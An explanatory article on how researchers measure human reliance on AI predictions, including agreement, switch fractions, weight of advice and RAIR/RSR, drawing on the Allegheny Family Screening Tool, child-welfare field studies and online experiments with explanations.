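# Measuring human reliance on AI predictions: agreement with the model, accuracy against outcomes and agreement with experts

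## What is reliance on an AI prediction, and what can a decision be compared with?

Human reliance on AI predictions is the extent to which people adopt a predictive model's output when the final decision is theirs. Psychologists, computer scientists and management scholars study it, mostly in settings where an organisation shows its staff a model's output and lets them decide.

Suppose a worker on a child protection hotline takes a call about a family. A statistical model that developers have fitted to records of past cases produces a prediction about this case. The worker considers the prediction along with everything else she knows, including information the model does not have, and decides whether somebody should investigate. To judge whether she used the prediction well, a researcher has to compare her decision with the model's recommendation, the outcome that the developers trained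 the model to predict, or the choice that experienced people make on the same case. These comparisons can lead to very different conclusions about the same worker.

### Reliance and trust

A person relies on an AI prediction when they adopt the model's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as the attitude that a system will help its users when the situation is uncertain, and reliance as behaviour an observer can see, such as whether a user accepts or rejects a piece of advice. Researchers can therefore ask people about their trust, but they have to record decisions to measure reliance. Some researchers infer a "demonstrated trust" from what people do, which means they are measuring something close to reliance.

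People's attitudes to a system can also differ from their behaviour. A person may follow a system she thinks little of to save time, lighten her workload, avoid risk or find out what the system can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives these as reasons for reliance that trust does not explain. Someone can also rate a model highly and still overrule it on a case where she knows something that its data lack. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of reliance, and weaker still of good reliance. The paper also treats over-reliance as an act, such as accepting generated code with a security hole in it, whatever the programmer felt about the tool.

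In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little, a distinction that Ibrahim and colleagues still build on. The term for what lies between, "appropriate reliance", goes back to the title of a 2004 article on trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. In their view, trust guides a person's intention to rely on automation but does not determine what the person then does.

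Later work on AI advice applied the term to individual decisions. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These classifications depend on what counts as correct advice, which the researcher must specify. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and they found the constructs fragmented even among those. Of the 22 studies, 20 had recruited novices, which leaves open how people behave when the decision is part of their job.

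### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Researchers have repeatedly studied decisions that people make on the job at the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, hotline staff have worked with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as an aid for "general protective service" referrals, reports that Pennsylvania law allows the county to investigate or dismiss. Intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day.

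*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool is used there, based on about 37 hours of observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Someone such as a teacher or relative calls the hotline. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up public records and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). The screener then recommends either screening the referral in, which means sending it for investigation, or screening it out. A supervisor reads the case report, the score and the screener's recommendation, and makes the final decision. Both the screener and the supervisor see the score and can disagree with it, so anyone who studies the tool has to say whose choice counts as "the decision".

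The same workplace is a fair example of reliance without much trust. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of those interviews, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it takes. They also knew little about how the tool calculates the score, which undermined their trust in it.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the score, which uses administrative records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and births. It also uses the type of allegation, which the first version left out. The developers used 45,801 records from 2010 to 2014 of children whose referrals the county had investigated. Each record had 451 variables. They fitted a LASSO regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors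 to zero, and 126 variables kept a nonzero weight.

The model estimates the probability that a child will enter court-ordered care outside the home within two years of the referral. Removal from the home is its predictive target, the recorded event that the developers trained it to predict. To turn probabilities into scores, the developers rank the children by predicted risk and divide the ranking into twentieths, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five per cent. A referral that names several children takes the highest score among them. For the second version, the developers report that if you pick at random one child who later went into care and one who did not, there is about a 76 per cent chance that the first has the higher predicted risk. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

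The county turns only some scores into recommendations, using rules it calls protocols. Under the rules in force in April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, if a referral scores 18 to 20 and the household has at least one child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects investigation. If the referral scores 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. For every other referral, the screener sees the score without a recommendation. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that in 2019, when the low-risk rule was narrower, 24 per cent of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol, 4 per cent under the low-risk one and 72 per cent under neither.

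The tool's target has changed too. The first version also contained a re-referral model, which predicted whether a child whose referral the county had dismissed would be reported again within two years. Screeners saw whichever of the two scores was higher. The developers dropped the re-referral model from the second version, which Allegheny County (2019) dates to December 2018. One of their reasons was that a custody dispute, with its frequent calls about the same issue, could produce a high score. Decisions from 2017 and 2019 are therefore responses to different models with different targets.

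The decision is only whether to investigate. Other people later decide whether to open a case or seek a child's removal. Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that neither the investigator nor any caseworker sees the score. But ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Robin Frank, a lawyer for parents whose seven-month-old daughter the county had taken into custody, said a caseworker had told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. This secondhand account does not establish that caseworkers routinely see scores. Whether they do matters for measurement, because a score seen by the people who decide on removal could help bring about the event it predicts.

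The tool appears to be still in use, as Allegheny County's undated public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense. The page also says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is a looser word than removal. The US Justice Department had been scrutinising the tool over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities, according to Associated Press reporting carried in WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Frank told ABA Journal that the department had opened an official investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

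### Three comparisons

D is the final decision on a case, coded 1 for "investigate" and 0 for "dismiss". A is the model's recommendation, coded the same way. Y is the recorded value of the predictive target. In Allegheny, Y is 1 if the child went into court-ordered care within two years and 0 if not. E is the decision that experienced decision-makers reach on the same case. The three measures are the share of cases in which D matches A, the share in which D matches Y and the share in which D matches E.

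| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | Pr(D = A) | How often does the person's decision match the model's recommendation? |
| Accuracy on the target | Pr(D = Y) | How often does the decision match the event that the records later show? |
| Agreement with experts | Pr(D = E) | How often does the person decide as experienced people do on the same case? |

Finding a value for each letter in the formulas takes some work. Where the county's protocols apply, A is the recommendation shown on the screen. For the other referrals, a researcher has to choose a cutoff and treat every score at or above it as a recommendation to investigate. A worker's decision to investigate a referral with a score of 15 would then count as agreement with the model if the cutoff were 13 and as disagreement if it were 18.

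Y is known only after the two years have passed. D is a decision about whether to investigate, while Y records whether the child was removed, so Pr(D = Y) pairs "investigate" with "the child was later removed" and "dismiss" with "the child was not". That pairing may not capture the purpose of screening, since the county's stated aims include catching conditions that may lead to future maltreatment and sparing families needless investigations.

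The researcher has to collect the data for E, because each referral in daily work ends in one final decision. This means giving the same cases to experienced workers and recording what they choose.

All three formulas also require an answer from a fixed list, such as yes or no. The free text of a large language model can be partly correct, and a question about a relationship or a career may have no agreed correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. In such cases Y is hard to define. Both kinds of mismatch are also weighted equally in the shares, so a needless investigation lowers accuracy on the target by the same amount as a dismissal that precedes a removal.

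### Ten referrals

The measures can give very different results. In an invented example, three workers, P, Q and R, each decide the same ten referrals and can see the model's recommendation for each one.

| Referral | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendation (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded outcome (Y) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
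| Experts' decision (E) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P decides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q decides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R decides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

P copies the model on every referral. R happens to match the later record on every referral, which no real worker could count on doing. Q mostly decides as the experts would. Counting the matches gives:

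| Worker | Agreement with the model | Accuracy on the target | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Q | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| R | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A different worker comes first on each measure. The order is R, P, Q by accuracy on the target and Q, P, R by agreement with experts.

Referrals 1, 2, 6 and 7 contribute nothing to these differences, because the model's recommendation, the later record and the experts' decision all agree, and all three workers decided the same way. On referral 9, the experts would have investigated and none of the three workers did. The workers' decisions differ only on the other five referrals.

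Q and R agree with the model equally often, so a manager who had only the agreement figures could not tell them apart. Q departs from the model on referrals 3, 4 and 8, and R on 4, 5 and 10. The model's recommendations match the record on seven of the ten referrals. Judged against the record, all three of R's departures correct an error, which raises R's total to ten. Q's departure on referral 4 also corrects an error, but the other two replace a match with a mismatch, so Q ends at six. The model's recommendations match the experts' decisions on six referrals. By that standard, all three of Q's departures are improvements, which raises Q's total to nine, while R gains one match, loses two and ends at five.

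The choice of standard also changes which of P's decisions count as errors. P always follows the model, so every error in the recommendations becomes P's error. These errors are on referrals 4, 5 and 10 when measured against the record, and on referrals 3, 4, 8 and 9 when measured against the experts. Only referral 4 is on both lists.

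## Does agreement with the model show that the model influenced the decision?

A high rate of agreement with the model does not show that the model influenced anyone. A call screener and a model that draw on the same family history can reach the same conclusion independently. In the invented example of ten referrals, worker P copied the model every time, but a researcher who had only P's final decisions could not have ruled out that P ignored the model and reached the same answers alone.

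A screener and a model can often agree without the model influencing the screener. Suppose each is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent even if the screener never sees the model's output. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often. Even a screener and a model that each dismiss 90 per cent of referrals at random will agree on 82 per cent of them.

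Ibrahim and colleagues object to agreement as a measure of reliance for this reason, but researchers still use it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people who judged listings from the German market with AI advice, defines "adherence" only as a match between the participant's verdict and the advice. It also asks participants to rate how much the AI influenced their decisions, from 1 to 5. These ratings may help, although people do not always know what influenced them and may not want to admit it.

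### Counting switches

A more direct approach is to record what the person thinks before she sees the recommendation. If I is this initial judgement, the researcher can calculate:

Switch fraction = Pr(D = A, given that I ≠ A)

The switch fraction leaves out every case where the person and the model agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used measures of this kind with 249 people who answered logic questions. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less.

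In one image-labelling experiment, agreement with the model was much higher than the switch fraction. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to label blurred images. For each image, a worker chose one of 16 categories, saw the recommendation of a model that was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then keep the first answer or switch to the model's. Workers in the control group switched in 64.0 per cent of the rounds in which they had disagreed with the model, or 30.5 per cent of all rounds. These figures imply that workers had already agreed with the model on about 52 per cent of the images before they saw its recommendation. Final agreement was therefore about 83 per cent, and most of it was not caused by the recommendation.

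A study can report switches to the model's answer as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases where the person first disagreed with the model. Someone whose first answers match the model's 90 per cent of the time can switch on at most 10 per cent of all cases, even if she switches every time she disagrees. Dividing by the number of disagreements removes that limit, but it may leave very few cases to count, and the rate is undefined if there are none.

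Some influence never appears as a switch. When the advice agrees with a person's first answer, she may become surer of it and stop looking for evidence against it. If there are more than two options, the advice may lead her to drop her first answer for a third one, which Almog's interface did not allow. Advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people with AI advice suspend judgement less often than people without it. Paying for correct answers made people more willing to say they did not know, but still less willing than people without advice. A switch fraction that covers only committed answers would miss this effect.

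Other switches happen because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. To subtract these switches, a researcher needs a comparison group that takes a second look without advice.

Switching also depends on how confident people were in their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with the AI. Higher confidence in the first answer went with lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 would mean no association), after adjustment for whether each answer was correct. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it suggests that one group can have a lower switch fraction than another because its members are more confident in their first answers, whatever they think of the model.

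### Measuring how far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

Weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

If a person's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and her final estimate is 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that she did not move and a value of 1 that she adopted the advice. Other combinations are harder to interpret:

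| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | Moved halfway to the advice |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | Moved away from the advice |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 1.5 | Moved past the advice |
| 59 | 60 | 57 | 2 | Moved slightly away from advice that was already close |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | Undefined | Started at the advice and moved away |

The absolute values hide the direction of the movement, so a person who moves away from the advice can get the same value as one who moves halfway toward it. Small gaps between the first estimate and the advice produce very large values. Researchers have to decide whether to drop, cap or keep such cases, and the average can depend on that choice. An average of 0.5 can also occur when half the group ignored the advice and half adopted it.

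The formula can't be applied directly to a child welfare score, because the screener's decision is not a number. A researcher would have to ask the screener to estimate the risk that the score predicts, before and after she sees the score.

Both measures are difficult to apply to conversations with large language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the user and the system go back and forth, so the system may have shaped even the user's first judgement. Their proposed replacements include the edit distance between a user's draft and the final text (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) and a record of how much the user adopts at each turn.

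### When to show the advice, and to whom

Researchers usually obtain the first judgement with a "judge-advisor" design, which comes from research on how people take advice from other people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical procedure. The participant reads a profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction and rates her confidence from 1 to 7. She then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, makes a final prediction and rates her confidence again. A change in confidence can show that the AI influenced her even if her answer stayed the same.

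*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance on the assumption that a person can first make her own prediction and then consults the AI's before deciding. Someone who reads only the AI's recommendation has no prediction of her own to compare it with.

But asking for a first judgement can change how people use the advice. Buçinca and colleagues, whose work is described in a later paper by He and colleagues, tested this step as a remedy for over-reliance. They made some people decide first and update afterwards, showed others the advice only on request, and made others wait for it. These interventions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A sequential experiment may therefore understate how much people would follow the same advice if they saw it from the start. People may also defend an answer because they have committed to it, or rush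 the first answer because they can still change it. Almog tried to discourage rushing by letting workers choose only between their own answer and the model's after the recommendation appeared.

Many workplaces show people the model's advice from the start. An Allegheny County screener sees the score before she recommends anything, so a researcher with the county's records has her decision (D) and the advice (A) but no initial judgment (I). This setup is closer to how people work, but the researcher can calculate only agreement.

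Random assignment can reveal influence without a first judgement. The researcher computes a recommendation for every case but shows it on only a random half of them:

Effect on agreement = Pr(D = A, recommendation shown) − Pr(D = A, recommendation hidden)

If people's decisions match a model's recommendations 68 per cent of the time when the recommendations are hidden and 80 per cent of the time when they are visible, showing the recommendations raised agreement by 12 percentage points. The 68 per cent is the agreement that would have happened anyway. The 12-point rise is an average, so it does not identify which decisions changed. If seeing a recommendation makes some people more likely to follow it and others less likely, the two effects partly cancel out.

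A researcher can also randomise the content of the advice, showing "investigate" to some people and "dismiss" to others for the same case. This separates the effect of the advice's content from the effect of receiving any advice, which may make people take longer or feel watched. The method is harmless with invented cases, but with real families it would mean deliberately giving screeners wrong advice, so field researchers look for accidents that come close to random assignment.

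### Two field studies of risk scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had just introduced a model with the same scale and predictive target as Allegheny's, and it randomly assigned teams to see the score or not and filmed 52 of their meetings. The researchers could transcribe 41 of the recordings, which covered 207 referrals. Teams with access to the score were told to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before opening the score. The transcripts therefore contain rare examples of first judgements from real work.

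The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the team had planned to dismiss the referral because the child already had an open one. After seeing a score of 20, the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose merging the two.

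Otherwise, teams welcomed scores that matched their view and gave little weight to scores in the middle. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually attributed the difference to what the model left out or overweighted. One team dismissed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were in the past and the county had already investigated them.

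Some of the teams discussed their referrals without the score, so the two changed decisions do not give a switch fraction of 2 in 207. It is also unclear whether a score of 10 can count as disagreement.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no association (a coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04). They take this to confirm that scores rarely changed decisions. It is weaker evidence than the transcripts, because caseworkers and the model both use a family's history, so an association could have appeared without any influence. The estimate is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from those two numbers, the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be between 0.15 and 3 times the odds at a score of 1.

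The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Still, the larger randomised trial in the same county also found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers with access to scores in that trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers many more cases but has no transcripts. Vaithianathan is also one of the Allegheny tool's developers. The study looks at a large, unnamed county in the western United States, where teams could see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a fault in the case management system. If the same kinds of referral come up in both, whether a team could see the score was close to random.

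The data contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, one for each child on each referral, although the main regressions on screening use at most 22,792. In the simplest regression, teams that could see the score investigated 3.6 percentage points fewer referrals, with a standard error of 1.1. With adjustments for supervisor, date and type of case, the estimate for very-low-risk referrals was 3.7 points fewer, but the standard error was 2.3, so the difference could be due to chance. The abstract reports fewer investigations of low-risk referrals and no effect on higher-risk ones. But the adjusted regression implies about 4.8 points more investigations in the high-risk category, and one passage in the results describes an increase in the low-risk rate.

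The comparison between mornings and afternoons is also weak. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their limitations that unreliable timestamps ruled out the difference-in-differences design described in the abstract, which would have compared how morning and afternoon decisions each changed when the tool arrived. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 for both. This gap is in the opposite direction to the reported effect, and without reliable earlier data it is hard to know how much of it existed before the tool.

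The screen's colour labels allow a tighter comparison, because two referrals with almost the same predicted risk can fall on either side of a category boundary. At the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"), Haim and Vaithianathan found that referrals on the red side were investigated more often. They found no effect at most other boundaries, and the investigation rate unexpectedly fell at the boundary from "very low" to "low". The labels may have some influence of their own, although tests of several boundaries will occasionally show a jump by chance.

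The effects also faded after the first months, while teams' recorded use of the tool seemed to increase, so records of teams opening the score are also a poor measure of its influence.

Neither study's evidence on influence shows whether the teams responded well to the scores. The Douglas County team that dismissed a referral with a score of 19 may have spared a family a needless investigation or missed a child in danger. Neither model uses the allegation in the current report, so a team that departs from the score may be doing so because of that allegation.

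### When somebody is watching

When employers monitor how often staff follow a model, the staff may change how often they follow it. The workers in Almog's experiment hoped for a second job at double the pay, and a human resources specialist rated them for that job. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy. For a random two-thirds of the workers, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the model's answer, and these workers knew that the specialist could see this. Almog told all the workers that the specialist was instructed to rate them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task.

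| Outcome among 449 workers | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's answer, all rounds | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, rounds with initial disagreement | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in first answers could be due to chance. Workers whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer over those answers but were not measurably more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog simulated the control group rejecting a random 14 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted. The group's improvement from first to final answers fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points in the group whose switching was visible.

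Almog models the choice as a threshold. Suppose a worker believes her first answer is right with probability p and the model's with probability κ. To get the most answers right, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects to lose points for switching, she switches only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the accuracy she will give up to avoid the penalty. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, she keeps an answer she thinks is 80 per cent likely to be right, even though she thinks the model's answer is more likely to be right.

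The workers had some reason to expect a penalty. Almog later paid some of them to rate other workers on expected accuracy. These raters added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching. The effect was just as large even among workers who knew that the specialist had heard about their strong records.

This was a half-hour labelling job, and monitoring could have the opposite effect elsewhere. Some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the score, and one Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Staff who expect criticism for overriding a model may agree with it more when someone counts their overrides. In either case, the agreement rate partly reflects what workers think their manager wants.

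### The same switch fraction, opposite results

Agreement measures how often people's decisions match the model's. If a study also records people's judgements before they see the model's prediction, or includes a randomised comparison, a researcher can estimate how much the model changed their decisions. Neither figure shows whether the changes improved the decisions. The workers in Almog's study lost accuracy by switching to the model's answer less often, because the model was right on 85 per cent of the images and their own first answers were right on about 55 per cent. If the model had been less accurate than the workers, switching less would probably have helped them.

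Suppose two workers each disagree with a model on ten yes-or-no cases, and the model is right on five of them. Both workers switch to the model's answer on five cases, so both have a switch fraction of 0.5. One switches on the five cases where the model is right and gets all ten right, while the other switches on the five where it is wrong and gets all ten wrong. A researcher needs the correct answers to tell these workers apart. Measures such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) use those answers to count correct switches and correct refusals to switch separately.

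## How do correct answers separate appropriate from excessive reliance?

Most experiments on appropriate reliance use tasks with a fixed correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, so researchers can tell whether switching to the AI's answer corrected a mistake or introduced one. But in child protection, the recorded outcome may be the wrong standard for judging the decision.

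### Eight combinations

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare how three approaches label them:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
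| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
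| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, every correct final decision counts as appropriate reliance, whatever the first judgement was. The share of "appropriate" decisions therefore equals the accuracy of the final decisions.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They think it matters whether a physician gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model or would have got it wrong anyway. They therefore label a case only if either the person or the model, but not both, starts out right. They doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person abandons an answer she shared with the model.

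Also in 2023, Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view to describe how much a technology influences its users' decisions. Its labels cover all eight combinations. "Over-reliance" here means that the model's answer replaced the person's own, and "beneficial" or "detrimental" describes the result.

The approaches differ most on a person who starts wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. She has over-relied under the traditional view, although she might have made the same mistake without the model. The appropriateness view has no label for this case. The approaches also have very different names for switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one. This is the best result advice can have, but the dominance view's term for it is "beneficial over-reliance". A reader who sees an over-reliance rate in a paper has to find out which definition the researchers used.

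When there is no record of people's first judgements, as at the Allegheny hotline, researchers can use only the traditional labels. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing judgement with a second model, fitted to decisions that people made without AI. They acknowledge that this would only approximate what the person would have decided.

### RAIR, RSR and accuracy after disagreement

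Schemmer and colleagues turn their four labels into two rates:

RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

RSR = right first answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

A third measure combines good switches and good refusals:

Accuracy after initial disagreement = right final decisions / cases where the first judgement differed from the advice

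In an invented example, a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases and first disagrees with the model in 40 of them. The model is right in 25 of the 40 and the person in 15. She switches to the model's answer in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 15 where it is wrong. Her RAIR is 15/25 = 0.60 and her RSR is 9/15 = 0.60. She has switched 21 times in 40, a switch fraction of 0.525, and ends up right in 15 + 9 = 24 of the 40 cases. Two other people face the same disagreements. One always switches and the other never does:

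| Measure | Switches selectively | Always switches | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch fraction | 0.525 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The person who always switches has the worst possible RSR, and by the appropriateness view she over-relies whenever the model is wrong and she was right. She is still more accurate than the person who tries to choose. Accuracy after disagreement is a weighted average of RAIR and RSR, where RAIR is weighted by how often the model is right when the two disagree and RSR by how often the person is. The model is right more often here, so RAIR counts for more.

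Together, RAIR and RSR show whether a person can tell good advice from bad, which accuracy alone does not. A person who switches at random does so equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, so her two rates add up to about 1. The people who always or never switch also have a sum of 1. The selective person has a sum of 1.2, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to be more accurate than copying the model would make her.

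RAIR and RSR leave out the 60 cases where she and the model agreed from the start. Suppose both were right in 50 of these and wrong in 10, and she kept her answer every time. Then 10 of her 26 final errors are in cases that neither rate covers.

The same behaviour can produce three different over-reliance rates. The traditional rate is the share of wrong advice she accepted, which is 16 of 25 cases, or 64 per cent. A second rate counts only the cases where she was initially right and the model was wrong. She gave up her answer in 6 of those 15 cases, or 40 per cent. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define the over-reliance rate as right answers given up divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 in 40, or 15 per cent.

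Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the model alone. They do not treat any particular RAIR or RSR as appropriate in every task. In the example, her first answers were right in 65 cases, the model in 75 and her final answers in 74, so she narrowly fails the test. To beat the model, she had to gain more cases by keeping right answers against wrong advice than she lost by refusing right advice, but she gained 9 and lost 10.

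The dominance view also uses odds ratios. *Under what influence*, a 2026 paper by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, including Cabitza, defines "automation bias" as the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice divided by the odds of keeping it. The paper calculates both odds over all cases, so in the example the ratio is (6/94) / (9/91), or about 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that people who started out right usually switched when the advice was wrong. "Self-anchoring bias" applies to people who start wrong and get right advice. It is the odds of refusing the advice divided by the odds of taking it, about 0.63 in the example.

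Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that these ratios capture the same effects as RAIR and RSR, and prefer the two rates because they are easier to interpret. The ratios and rates give the same answer about which outcome was more common, but the ratios also depend on the total number of cases. If the study contained only the 40 disagreements, the same behaviour would give an automation bias of 0.61 instead of 0.65, while RSR would stay at 0.60.

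### Do explanations help people use advice?

Schemmer and colleagues tested whether explanations improve RAIR and RSR. They recruited 200 people online and asked each to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered before and after seeing the model's prediction. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that contributed most to the prediction. The model was generally right on 86 per cent of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was right on eight of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the model was, and gave feedback only on two practice reviews. Each correct answer earned 12 cents.

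| Outcome among 199 participants | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| First answers correct | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers correct | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The small difference in RSR could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people switch more often, because RSR should have fallen if that were their only effect.

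They also take the RSR of 72 per cent in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which is doubtful. These participants kept their first answer in about 70 per cent of the cases where the model was right and they were wrong, and in 72 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong and they were right. They seem to have kept their answers regardless of the advice. In the group with explanations, the figures were 61 and 69 per cent, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the researchers did not test that gap directly. Neither group did significantly better with the advice than alone, so neither met the researchers' own definition of appropriate reliance.

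Participants who trusted the model more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people switch more often without making them better at choosing when to switch. The explanations did not change how much people trusted the model.

Casolin and colleagues found a different result. Their 274 participants named the bird species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species to help them. The model was right on seven. Some participants saw only the model's answer. Others also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that most influenced that answer, similar photographs from the model's training data, or both.

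| Group | RAIR | RSR | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

People who saw only highlighting had a lower RAIR than people who saw no explanation, the opposite of the hotel-review result, but this difference could be due to chance. The differences were clearer for people who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting. They had a higher RAIR than people who saw only highlighting, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The photographs seem to have made the model's answer more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Final accuracy alone would not have shown this, because it was between 63 and 67 per cent in every group.

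People were also much better at choosing when to switch than in the hotel-review experiment. Without explanations, they switched to the model's correct answer in 41 per cent of the cases where their own was wrong, and gave up a correct answer in only 11 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong. One likely reason is that they could check the model's answer against the reference pictures, while there is no similar check for a hotel review.

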